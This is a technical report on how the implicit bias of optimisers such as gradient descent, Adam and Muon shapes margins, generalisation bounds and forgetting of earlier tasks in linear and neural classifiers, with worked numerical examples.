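Let γ be the largest margin in the chosen norm, and u a vector of norm 1 that attains it. Moving along u raises every score at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the exponential loss at a rate of at least γ times the loss. The steepest direction lowers the loss at least as fast. After small steps covering a total distance s, the loss is therefore at most e^(−γs) times its starting value, and every score is at least γs minus a constant. The norm of the weights is at most s plus their starting norm, so the smallest score divided by the norm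 must approach γ as s grows.

When the only signed training example is (2, 1), every gradient is a multiple of it, so gradient descent moves in that direction and approaches the Euclidean max-margin solution, (2/5, 1/5). Sign descent always moves along (1, 1) and approaches the max-norm solution, (1/3, 1/3). The direction (2, 1) has the larger Euclidean margin, 2.24 against 2.12, but (1, 1) has the larger max-norm margin, 3 against 2.5. The two classifiers agree on the training example but disagree on a new input at (1, −1.5), which the first labels positive and the second negative.

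With the optimiser AdaGrad, the final direction of the weights can depend on the starting point and the step size, even for a linear classifier. AdaGrad divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite on separable data, so the divisors settle at values that depend on where training starts and how large the steps are.

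### Adam and its stability constant

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of recent squared gradients (v). It moves the weight by an amount proportional to

m / (√v + ε),

where the stability constant ε prevents division by zero. Its default value in PyTorch, a common software library, is 10^(−8). When a gradient changes slowly, m is close to the gradient and √v is close to its absolute value. If ε is negligible, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent.

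*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) summarises two earlier results that appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed ε, the small constant added to Adam's denominator, and found that Adam maximises the max-norm margin. Wang and colleagues (2022) kept ε and found that Adam eventually maximises the Euclidean margin. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so any fixed ε eventually dominates the denominator. Adam then divides every gradient by almost the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent with a large step size.

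Fan and Szepesvári showed in September 2026 that a single run can pass through both phases, and calculated how long they last. They analysed Adam with gradients from the whole dataset and step sizes that shrink like t^(−a). If a is between 1/3 and 1, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to

(log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)).

At that time the classifier still has a nearly maximal max-norm margin. Reaching a Euclidean margin larger than that of any max-norm solution takes far longer, because the number of steps needed grows like a power of 1/ε. With the default ε of 10^-8 and step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, the earlier time is about 340 multiplied by a constant that depends on the data and the initial step size. The later time is a power of 10^8 whose exponent the paper doesn't determine. If the step sizes shrink like 1/t, the later time is exponential in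 a power of 1/ε.

The delay has the same cause as the slow convergence of gradient descent. By the time the updates change, the weights have a norm of about log(1/ε), so they must move a comparable distance to change direction noticeably. But from then on, the distance they travel grows only logarithmically with the sum of the step sizes. So although the Euclidean limit is correct, most runs would stop long before reaching it. This supports the many theorists who set ε to zero because they consider that version closer to Adam in practice.

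The max-norm solution can differ considerably from the Euclidean one on larger problems too. *From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) studies Gaussian data in which the number of classes grows in proportion to the dimension. With full-batch Adam, each class's weight vector ends up about 37 degrees from that class's mean. If training instead rescales each class's gradient to the same Euclidean length, the weight vectors align with the class means.

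### Training on a few examples at a time

The results above assume that each step uses the whole dataset. Plain gradient descent keeps its Euclidean bias with batches of any size, but Adam can lose its max-norm bias. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, analysed Adam without ε on one example at a time. In this setting, v is a running average of the squared gradients of individual examples. Gradients from different examples can partly cancel in m, but their squares cannot in v, so the ratio m/√v is no longer close to ±1.

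They proved that on some datasets this version of Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin solution, provided the loss tends to zero and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. One such dataset has the signed examples (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). Within each example, all the features have the same absolute value, so v is the same for every weight, and dividing by √v scales every weight's update equally. The Euclidean solution is (19, 13, 11, 5)/48, while the first two weights of every max-norm solution are both 1/3. In experiments, Adam with a batch size of 1 approached the Euclidean direction and full-batch Adam approached a max-norm one.

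On other datasets, the limit may be neither. Baek and colleagues trained on ten random points in 50 dimensions and found that Adam with a batch size of 1 went in a third direction, closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam's. When v has a very long memory, they approximate Adam by a simpler algorithm that maximises a margin in a norm determined by the data.

Sign descent has a more serious problem with small batches. Its steps have a fixed length, so an example that the model already classifies confidently moves the weights as far as one it gets wrong. For example, the vector (1, 1) correctly classifies the signed examples (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The first example always moves the weights along (1, −1), and the second along (−1, 1). If training starts from zero and uses one example at a time, the weights stay on the line through these two vectors, where they always misclassify at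 least one example. The full-batch gradient at zero averages the two examples, so the first full-batch step is along (1, 1).

*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) proves that without momentum, no batch size below the full dataset guarantees success on every separable dataset. The analysis covers a family of norms that includes those of sign descent and Muon. Momentum helps because it averages gradients over several batches before the optimiser discards their magnitudes. The margin then comes close to the maximum, and gets closer with larger batches or a longer momentum memory. Baek and colleagues proved that sign descent with momentum, known as Signum, keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size if the memory is long enough.

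### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. A matrix stretches space by different factors in perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of the matrix written out as one long vector. In its ideal form, Muon averages recent gradients and sets every non-zero singular value of the result to 1. Without the averaging, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) credit Fan and colleagues (2025) with proving that ideal Muon maximises the spectral-norm margin of linear classifiers.

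Calculating singular values exactly takes a lot of computation, so implementations approximate this step. They divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, usually 10^(−7), then apply a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues proved that if the polynomial is applied any fixed number of times and ε is positive, Muon converges to the Frobenius max-margin direction, as gradient descent does.

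As with Adam, this happens because the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε. The matrix that enters the polynomial is then close to zero, where the polynomial multiplies every singular value by the same factor, 3.4445. Five rounds multiply them by about 485, which changes the gradient's size but not its direction. The remaining errors have a finite sum, so Muon stays within a bounded distance of gradient descent while the weights grow without limit.

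For the logistic loss without momentum, and with inputs of Frobenius norm at most 1, the theorem requires a constant step size below about 8 × 10^(−10) at the default settings. This is far below ordinary learning rates, so the theorem does not show that practical runs lose the spectral bias.

Removing ε does not necessarily restore the spectral bias either. Wu and colleagues use a single example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The diagonal entries of the Frobenius solution are in the ratio 2 to 1, and those of the spectral solution are equal. Without ε, five rounds of the standard polynomial produce entries of about 0.69 and 1.11, so training from zero converges to a direction that maximises neither margin. The spectral bias returns if the number of rounds grows logarithmically during training. This works with a fixed ε for a simpler cubic polynomial, but the proof for the standard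 polynomial requires an ε that changes with the gradient.

### Adam and Muon in networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, combine the results on networks with those on optimisers. They show that Adam without ε converges in direction to a KKT point of the max-norm margin problem. For ideal Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. If Muon trains some of the weights and Adam the rest, as often happens in practice, the norm is a hybrid of these two norms.

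Their analysis uses infinitely small steps and a learning rate that decays fast enough. It also assumes that the weights converge in direction with a positive margin, which Lyu and Li did not have to assume for gradient flow. The network must be smooth, so the result covers squared ReLU but not ordinary ReLU. As with gradient descent, a KKT point need not have the largest margin.

### Consequences for earlier tasks

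The sequential-training theorems of Evron and colleagues and of Jung and colleagues rely on Euclidean geometry. They do not automatically apply to models trained with Adam or Muon, which need not approach the Euclidean joint max-margin solution. The joint max-norm and spectral solutions also classify every example correctly, so a different margin isn't necessarily bad for old tasks. But the results on Adam and Muon concern a single dataset and don't show that training on one task after another reaches those solutions.

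Sign descent can fail to learn two tasks together, however many times it alternates between them. Suppose the signed examples (3, −1) and (−1, 3) belong to different tasks. Starting from zero, full-batch sign descent on each task in turn moves the weights back and forth along the line where they sum to zero, and every point on that line gets at least one task wrong. Adam without ε does the same if it resets its running averages at the start of each task. Gradient descent leaves the line because every step on either task increases the sum of the weights.

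If Adam keeps its averages from one task to the next, the outcome may differ, for the same reason that training on single examples changes Adam's bias. Restoring ε is less likely to help, because Adam behaves like gradient descent only while the gradients are much smaller than ε, and misclassified examples in a new task make the gradients large again.

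## What margin maximisation explains about generalisation

For linear classifiers, a large margin on the training set limits the error on new examples, however many weights the classifier has. This guarantee is hard to extend to neural networks. When some training labels are wrong, stopping gradient descent well before it nears the maximum margin can reduce the error on new examples.

### Why the number of weights drops out

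Suppose that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same source. Let n be the number of training examples, R the length of the longest input and γ the largest possible margin. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the max-margin classifier's error rate on new examples is at most a constant times

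R²/(γ²n) + log(1/δ)/n.

If R is ten times γ and n is 10,000, the first term is 1%. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so 1% gives only the scale. For the three examples in the earlier drawing, R is 5 and γ is 2.12, so the first term is 1.85, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula. The Perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958, shows why. It starts with all weights at zero and goes through the signed examples one at a time, adding an example x to the weights w whenever w gets it wrong. Let u be a vector of length 1 that gives every example a score of at least γ. Each mistake then raises w·u by at least γ. It also raises ‖w‖² by at most R², because the Perceptron adds x only when w·x is zero or negative. After M mistakes, w·u is at least Mγ and ‖w‖ is at most R√M. Since w·u cannot exceed ‖w‖, M is at most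 R²/γ².

With R/γ = 10, the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many features the inputs have. In a single pass through 10,000 random examples, its average chance of a mistake is therefore at most 1%. Hanneke and Kontorovich proved that if the Perceptron cycles through the training set until it makes no mistakes, its final classifier satisfies the same error bound as the max-margin classifier. Up to constants, no algorithm can guarantee a lower error unless the number of features is smaller than R²/γ².

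Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin only slowly, so a bound for any classifier with a large margin is more useful in practice. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proved the best possible bound of this kind, ending a series of improvements that began in 1999. For inputs of length at most 1, the first term becomes ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n), which is 5.6% for the numbers above. The extra logarithm is unavoidable, because on some data a classifier with this margin has an error of that order. If a small fraction of the training examples have margins below γ, the bound rises by that fraction plus a term that shrinks as n grows, so a single such example doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

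These bounds cover only new examples from the same source as the training set. After a model has trained on a second task, a large margin on that task guarantees nothing about the first. If sequential training reached the joint max-margin solution, the bound would cover the pooled data from all the tasks, but it would use the joint margin, which is never larger than the largest margin achievable on any one task alone.

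### Margin bounds for networks

Each layer of a network can stretch its input, so a wide gap between the scores may only mean that the weights are large. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) corrects for this using the product of the layers' spectral norms, which in a ReLU network limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves. The paper multiplies this product by a factor that measures how far the weights are from a fixed reference, such as zero, and calls the result the spectral complexity, C. If the correct class leads every other class by more than γ on all but a fraction L of the training examples, the error rate on new examples is at most L plus a term of order RC/(γ√n), ignoring logarithmic factors and a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. Here n is the number of training examples and R measures the size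 of the inputs. The bound depends explicitly on the network's width only through a logarithm.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but after normalisation by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels, so the normalised margin distinguishes learning from memorising. It is less reliable across datasets. By this measure, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can generalise only from CIFAR-100. A penalty on the norm of the weights barely changed the margins or the test error.

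Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse with more data, which is a more serious problem. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of a related paper rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of almost 5. The norms in the bounds grew faster than √n. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

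Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all such bounds. A uniform bound limits the gap between training error and test error for every classifier in some set. They constructed a linear problem in which any such bound fails, even if the set contains only classifiers that the training algorithm produces. Each input has a few signal features, which determine the label, and a very large number of noise features. The algorithm takes one gradient step from zero, after which the signal contributes 4 to the product of label and score on every example, whether from the training set or new. The noise contributes about 32 more on a training example, because the weights were fitted to that example's noise. On a new example the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right.

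If we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the signal, the label times the score drops to about 4 − 32 = −28 for each example, so the classifier gets every one wrong. This altered dataset was as likely as the original. A uniform bound must hold for nearly all datasets, so it must cover the gap between this 100% error and the same classifier's tiny test error, which makes it too loose to guarantee anything useful. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their proof applies only to bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, and that uniform convergence might still work when training includes an explicit penalty on the weights.

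### Two replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can work indirectly. They apply it to a substitute classifier that resembles the trained one but has memorised less, and bound the difference between the two separately. In linear regression, the substitute is the smallest-norm fit to the training data with the label noise removed. Uniform convergence can therefore still be part of an explanation, but this approach requires knowing which part of the classifier to discard. For regression, after correcting an error, they need the same conditions as an earlier analysis and obtain essentially the same bound.

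*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the maximum margin directly instead of uniform convergence. In its linear problem, each example, multiplied by its label, is a fixed signal vector μ of length 1 plus random noise in the d − 1 perpendicular dimensions, with variance σ² in each. When d is much larger than the number of examples n, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a classifier can memorise them all. A classifier that ignores μ and uses only the memorised noise has a margin of about √(dσ²/n).

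Suppose this margin is 2. A classifier that uses only μ has a margin of 1 and is always right on new examples. The max-margin classifier mixes μ and the memorised noise in the ratio 1 to 2 and has a margin of √5, or about 2.24. With 100 times as many dimensions as examples, it gets only about 0.6% of new examples wrong, because their noise is nearly perpendicular to the memorised noise. But a classifier that uses only the memorised noise has a margin of 2, which is 89% of the maximum, and does no better than guessing. Reversing the sign of μ in the max-margin mixture gives a classifier that still has 60% of the maximum margin but is wrong on nearly every new example.

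Glasgow and colleagues proved that every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has a small error in this problem, under conditions where uniform convergence and ordinary margin bounds fail. They proved a similar result for a two-layer network with an activation slightly smoother than ReLU, on data that no linear classifier can separate. Both results require correct labels. For networks, training is also not guaranteed to find a nearly maximal margin.

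The starting point can matter a great deal. Gradient descent from zero is safe because its first step already mixes μ and the noise in the ratio 1 to 2. If earlier training has left the weights at −5μ, gradient descent still moves along the same mixture, so every training score rises five times as fast as the weight on μ. The classifier fits the training set once the weight on μ has risen from −5 to −4, but this weight becomes positive only when the training scores reach 20. Reaching 20 takes about 500 million steps with the average logistic loss and a step size of 0.2. Until then, the classifier fits the training set perfectly but gets most new examples wrong.

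### Fitting wrong labels

Researchers call it benign overfitting when a classifier fits every training example, including those with wrong labels, and still predicts well. If we reverse 10% of the training labels in the problem of Glasgow and colleagues, the max-margin classifier memorises more noise, especially from the mislabelled examples, and gives less weight to μ. With 100 times as many dimensions as examples, its error on correctly labelled new examples rises from about 0.6% to 3.4%. With 1,000 times as many, and noise vectors of the same total length, the error is negligible because a new example's noise hardly overlaps with the memorised noise.

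In this problem, overfitting is benign if n/(dσ⁴) is large and the wrong labels are clearly a minority. This requires noise spread over many dimensions with little variance in each, and enough examples to reveal the signal. If σ is 1 and there are 100 times as many dimensions as examples, the classifier fits the training set but gets about 47% of new examples wrong. Earlier proofs for max-margin classifiers allow more general data than Glasgow and colleagues, but require more dimensions, at least of order n log n.

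Classification tolerates this kind of overfitting better than regression does. In the example with 10% wrong labels, the label times the score is at least 1 on every training example but averages only 0.16 on new ones. An average of 0.16 would be far too low if the score had to match the label's numerical value, but classification uses only the score's sign, which is usually right.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes problems where fitting wrong labels does harm. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·w\*)) for some fixed weight vector w\*. Because the labels are random, even w\* misclassifies some examples. But if the inputs span at least n dimensions, some linear classifier fits the n training examples perfectly.

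Their lower bound applies when only a few directions affect the label and the number of dimensions is of order n log n. With high probability, every classifier that fits the training set perfectly, including the max-margin classifier, then has an error rate above that of w\* by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). A larger margin therefore cannot bring the excess below this bound. To halve this minimum excess, n must be raised to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion.

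### Stopping before the classifier fits the noise

Gradient descent can avoid this problem by stopping before it fits every label. Wu and colleagues proved that if it starts from zero, takes small steps and stops at the right time, its expected loss on new examples approaches that of w\* as n grows. If the norm of w\* and the total variance of the inputs stay bounded, 16 times as many examples are enough to halve the proven bound on its excess error rate, ignoring logarithmic factors.

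They illustrate this with 1,000 training examples in 2,000 dimensions. The test loss and test error both came close to their best values partway through training, then rose as the classifier began to fit every label. The theorem shows what a well-chosen stopping time can achieve but gives no method for finding one, because its stopping time depends on w\*, which nobody knows in practice.

Stopping early acts somewhat like a penalty on the norm of the weights. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after t steps of gradient descent of size η with the weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty of (1/(2ηt))‖w‖². The two solutions are at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their norms is between 0.585 and 3.415. This holds for any smooth convex loss, provided the steps are small and the weights start at zero.

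### Rising loss and falling error

The loss on new examples can rise even while the error rate keeps improving. On a misclassified example, the logistic loss grows roughly in proportion to the norm of the weights. Suppose the label multiplied by the classifier's score is 1 for 90% of the new examples and −1 for the other 10%, giving an average loss of 0.41. Scaling up the weights doesn't change the predicted labels, but it does change the loss. Doubling the weights lowers the average loss to 0.33, because the total loss on the correctly classified examples falls by more than the total loss on the others rises. At four times the original weights the average loss is 0.42, and at eight times it is 0.80.

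Gradient descent makes the weights grow like log t. Soudry and colleagues proved that, as a result, the loss on a validation set (data kept out of training) eventually grows at least that fast if the max-margin classifier gets any of the set wrong. Wu and colleagues proved that in their noisy setting the expected loss on new examples goes to infinity. The predicted probabilities also remain wrong by at least a constant amount, because the classifier becomes certain about labels that are partly random.

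Soudry and colleagues show the effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum and a constant learning rate:

| Passes through the data | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

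The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. Anyone who stopped training when the loss began to rise would have ended up with a worse classifier, so Soudry and colleagues recommend monitoring the validation error instead. But the experiment is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves predictions, because nearly all of the drop in error came in the first 400 passes, while the network was still correcting mistakes on the training set. Between passes 2,000 and 4,000, when the training error was zero, the validation error fell by only 0.02 percentage points.

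### Good predictions long before the limit

When the labels are correct, stopping early brings no such benefit, but waiting for the maximum margin isn't necessary either. Shamir (2021), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent reaches a good margin on most of the examples much sooner than the logarithmic convergence rate suggests, so slow convergence doesn't imply a long period of overfitting. If the largest margin is 0.01 and the inputs have length at most 1, a convergence rate of 1/log t by itself guarantees a positive margin only after about e^100 steps, ignoring constants.

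The proof compares the scores with the norm of the weights. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the average loss at time T is at most 1/(γ²T). With γ = 0.01, this is 10^(−4) at time 100 million. At most 1% of the examples can then have a loss above 0.01, so at least 99% have a score of at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Shamir also shows that the norm of the weights is at most twice that of the shortest max-margin vector with an equally low loss, so here it is at most about 18.4/γ. Dividing the score by the norm gives a margin of at least γ/4 on those examples.

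A quarter of the maximum margin on nearly all the examples is enough for an ordinary margin bound. For gradient descent from zero on the logistic loss with a step size of 1, Shamir proved that the error on new examples after T steps is at most of order

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability, this holds for every T at once. The bound therefore falls until T is about n and then stays level, however long training continues.

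The theorem assumes that some linear classifier has a margin of at least γ on every example the source can produce. This assumption excludes random labels, so the theorem does not conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for problems like those of Nagarajan and Kolter and of Glasgow and colleagues, where γ is so small relative to the length of the inputs that the bound exceeds 1.

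### Sensitivity to small changes and reliance on shortcuts

A large margin on the training set does not keep new examples far from the boundary. In the problem studied by Glasgow and colleagues, the max-margin classifier keeps training examples at least 2.24 from the boundary, but a typical new example is only 0.45 from it. The classifier that uses only μ keeps new examples at a distance of 1. The max-margin classifier is therefore easier to fool with a small, deliberate change to the input, even though it labels nearly all unaltered inputs correctly.

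Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks can have the same weakness. They assumed that the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular to one another. Gradient flow then leads to networks that generalise well, even with many more weights than examples, but small adversarial changes to the input can reverse their predictions. Other networks fit the same data and resist much larger changes, so the weakness comes from the bias of training.

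The same bias can favour a shortcut, a feature that usually agrees with the label but has no reliable connection to it. Suppose one feature always equals the label, so it is enough on its own to classify every example correctly. Another equals three times the label in 90% of examples and minus three times the label in the rest. If we add memorisable noise of the same length as before, the max-margin classifier gives the reliable feature a weight of about 0.12 and the shortcut a weight of about 0.16. Because the shortcut is three times as large, it contributes about 0.49 to the score, four times as much as the reliable feature. The classifier fits the exceptions in the training set by memorising their noise. On a new example where the shortcut has the wrong sign, the label times the score is about 0.12 − 0.49 = −0.36, so the classifier gets the label wrong.

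Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, prove that maximising the margin in a linear problem of this kind can favour the shortcut even without overparameterisation. They propose losses that push the examples towards equal margins instead of rewarding ever larger ones. In the linear problem, these losses make the classifier use only the reliable feature, and they also reduced shortcut use in several image and language tasks.

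### Different optimisers, different test errors

Adam and Muon maximise margins in other norms, so they can fit the same training data as another optimiser and still predict differently. Kim and colleagues proved in October 2026 that the difference can be large. They compare both with row normalisation, which rescales each class's gradient and aligns the weights with the class means. In their main model, the examples of each class scatter equally in all directions around a random mean, so the best boundary between two equally common classes is perpendicular to the line joining their means. Row normalisation comes close to this boundary, but full-batch Adam and exact Muon do not.

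In high dimensions, Adam, Muon and row-normalised gradient descent all have a test error close to zero, but their errors shrink at different rates as the dimension d grows. If the test noise has the same variance as the class means, the leading term in the ratio of Adam's error to row normalisation's is about e^(0.09d), or roughly 9,000 at d = 100. In an experiment with 60 classes in 20 dimensions, row-normalised gradient descent was more accurate than Adam and Muon on all 30 random datasets. It also had the lowest validation loss when Kim and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a 60-million-parameter language model.

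The ranking depends on the data. If the class means and the test noise vary most along the same input features, Adam can be more accurate than row normalisation, because it reduces the influence of the noisiest features. Rotating all the inputs at random restores row normalisation's advantage, since the noisy directions no longer line up with the individual weights that Adam rescales. The theory omits Adam's stability constant and covers only linear classifiers. It also doesn't compare these methods with plain gradient descent, so it doesn't show whether the Euclidean max-margin solution would do better or worse than the others.

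## What happens to an old task when training continues on a new one

Suppose a linear classifier has learned task 1 and training moves on to task 2, with no penalty, no stored examples and no return to task 1. This is the simplest test of claim (a), that the effect of an earlier task survives, and of claim (c), that one pass through the tasks is enough. If training on task 2 continues forever, the max-margin theorem determines the outcome. Reaching that outcome can take very little time or far longer than anyone could train.

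### The starting point disappears in the limit

By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the weights after t steps on task 2 are ŵ₂ log t plus a remainder, where ŵ₂ is task 2's max-margin solution. Task 1's entire contribution is in the remainder, which stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights therefore approaches that of ŵ₂, as it would have without training on task 1.

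The same formula gives a signed example x from task 1 a score of (ŵ₂·x) log t plus a bounded amount. If ŵ₂ misclassifies x, the classifier eventually will too, however high the score was before task 2. If ŵ₂ classifies x correctly, the classifier eventually will too, though it may misclassify x along the way. Training on task 1 can permanently determine the predicted label only if ŵ₂·x is exactly zero.

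The clearest case of this kind is an old example that is perpendicular to all of task 2's inputs. Every gradient step on task 2 adds a combination of those inputs to the weights, which leaves the old example's score unchanged. Its margin still shrinks towards zero because the norm of the weights keeps growing, but its predicted label stays the same.

Something similar happens in generative models. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old distribution with a new one. Maximum-likelihood training on new data alone drives the old distribution's share of the mixture to zero, even though the model still contains a correct copy of it.

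### Two tasks with one example each

The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows how long the old task stays solved in the simplest possible case. Each task has one example, a unit vector with label +1. The two examples, x₁ and x₂, satisfy x₁·x₂ = −s for some s between 0 and 1, and a larger s means more conflict between the tasks. One classifier can always solve both tasks, since w = x₁ + x₂ gives each example a positive score of 1 − s. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2), scaled to length 1, have s = 0.6.

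Training starts from zero and uses gradient flow on the exponential loss. During task 1 the weights are a multiple of x₁, and the score z₁ grows at the rate e^(−z₁). This means that e^(z₁) grows at a constant rate of 1, so after time t₁ the score is

A = ln(1 + t₁).

For t₁ = 1,000, A is 6.9. When training switches to task 2, the weights are Ax₁ and x₂ has a score of −sA, so the classifier gets it wrong. The score z₂ then grows at the rate e^(−z₂). After time t₂ it is

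z₂ = ln(t₂ + e^(−sA)).

The classifier gets task 2 right after less than one unit of time, and z₂ soon becomes very close to ln t₂.

To find the score on task 1, split the weights into a part along x₂ and a part perpendicular to it. Training on task 2 never changes the perpendicular part, which contributes (1 − s²)A to the score on task 1. The part along x₂ contributes −sz₂. Together they give

score on task 1 = (1 − s²)A − sz₂.

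The first term is fixed. The second grows without limit, but only logarithmically in t₂. The total reaches zero when z₂ = A(1 − s²)/s. Since z₂ is about ln t₂ and A is about ln t₁, the classifier starts to get task 1 wrong at about

t₂ = t₁^((1 − s²)/s).

The table gives the results for t₁ = 1,000. The two middle columns are times spent on task 2.

| s | Angle between x₁ and x₂ | Weights point in the joint max-margin direction | Classifier starts to get task 1 wrong | Score on task 1 at t₂ = 1,000, as a share of A |
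|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 102° | 250 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 127° | 16 | 1,600 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 154° | 2 | 4 | −71% |

With a step size of 0.2, a time of 1,600 corresponds to about 8,000 steps of gradient descent. By the theorem, the classifier will eventually get the old task wrong, but at s = 0.2 this forgetting would take more than 10^15 steps, so the old task is safe in practice.

The weights pass exactly through the joint max-margin direction on their way from x₁ to x₂. This happens when the two scores are equal, at about t₂ = t₁^(1−s). The classifier then has the largest possible margin on the two tasks together, but training continues past that point. The loss on task 2 falls steadily throughout, so someone who sees only task 2's data cannot tell when to stop.

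After equal training on both tasks at s = 0.6, accuracy on task 1 is still perfect, but its score has fallen from 6.9 to 0.28, which is 4% of the earlier value. The margin, which is the score divided by the norm of the weights, has fallen from 1 before task 2 to about 0.03, and the exponential loss on task 1 has risen from 0.001 to 0.76. After long, equal training on both tasks, the remaining share of the score is 1 − s − s², which is positive only if s is below 0.618.

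Evron and colleagues analyse the closest published case. They also give each task one example and use gradient flow on the exponential loss, but they stop training on each task at the same small loss instead of after the same time. For examples of length 1, this stopping rule leaves the same share of the score, 1 − s − s². Their squared hinge loss for task 1 at s = 0.6 is (1 − 0.04)², or 0.92, just below the threshold of 1.

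### What lengthens or shortens the delay

A higher score on task 1 delays forgetting, and more conflict between the tasks speeds it up. Doubling the score squares the time until the classifier gets task 1 wrong. At s = 0.6, that time is 1,600 after a thousand units of training on task 1, and about 2.5 million after a million units. With a thousand units of training, increasing the conflict to s = 0.9 cuts the time from 1,600 to 4.

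A higher score before dividing by the norm of the weights delays forgetting. A dataset with a larger margin can still be easier to forget. If x₁ has length 2 instead of 1, task 1's largest possible margin doubles and its score after t₁ = 1,000 rises from 6.9 to 8.3. But each movement of the weights along x₂ now changes that score twice as much, so at s = 0.6 the classifier starts to get task 1 wrong after about 83 units of time instead of 1,600.

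The logistic loss gives nearly the same times as the exponential loss at s = 0.2 and s = 0.6, but at s = 0.9 the time is about 12 instead of 4. The weights move more slowly at the start of task 2 because the slope of the logistic loss on a confident mistake never exceeds 1, while the slope of the exponential loss can be very large.

With several examples per task, each step on task 2 adds positive multiples of its signed examples to the weights. An old score can fall only if the old example has a negative inner product with at least one new example. Jung and colleagues use the sizes of these negative products to bound forgetting for tasks that recur in a cycle. They also divided the same six points into two tasks in two ways. Training on one task raised the loss on the other when the tasks strongly conflicted, and lowered it when they were better aligned. How much a model forgets therefore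 depends on how the data are divided into tasks, even if the pooled data are identical.

### Nearly perpendicular tasks

Tasks can conflict less in high dimensions, even with the same training algorithm. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) note in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* that two random vectors of length 1 in p dimensions typically have an inner product of size about 1/√p, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. If the inner product is negative, the exponent (1 − s²)/s is about 100, and a task trained for 1,000 units of time would last for about 10^300 units. If the inner product is positive, which happens half the time, training on task 2 raises the score on task 1.

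A new task interferes more when it has more examples. Suppose task 2 has n random examples of length 1, with n much smaller than p. The examples are nearly perpendicular, so training for time t₂ adds about ln t₂ times each example to the weights. Their effects on an old score have random signs and partly cancel, leaving a typical change of about √(n/p) × ln t₂. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, this is ten times the effect of one example. For a given training time, the change therefore depends on the number of dimensions per example.

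A similar effect can occur in neural networks trained in the kernel regime, where training is nearly linear. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies conditions on the sample sizes and training times under which plain gradient descent makes forgetting arbitrarily small. The analysis assumes that the tasks are perpendicular.

### Overparameterisation in linear regression

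The most direct evidence that overparameterisation alone can reduce forgetting comes from linear regression, where training on task 2 stops at the weights that fit task 2 exactly and are closest to the task 1 weights. The model can therefore keep some of what it learned from task 1.

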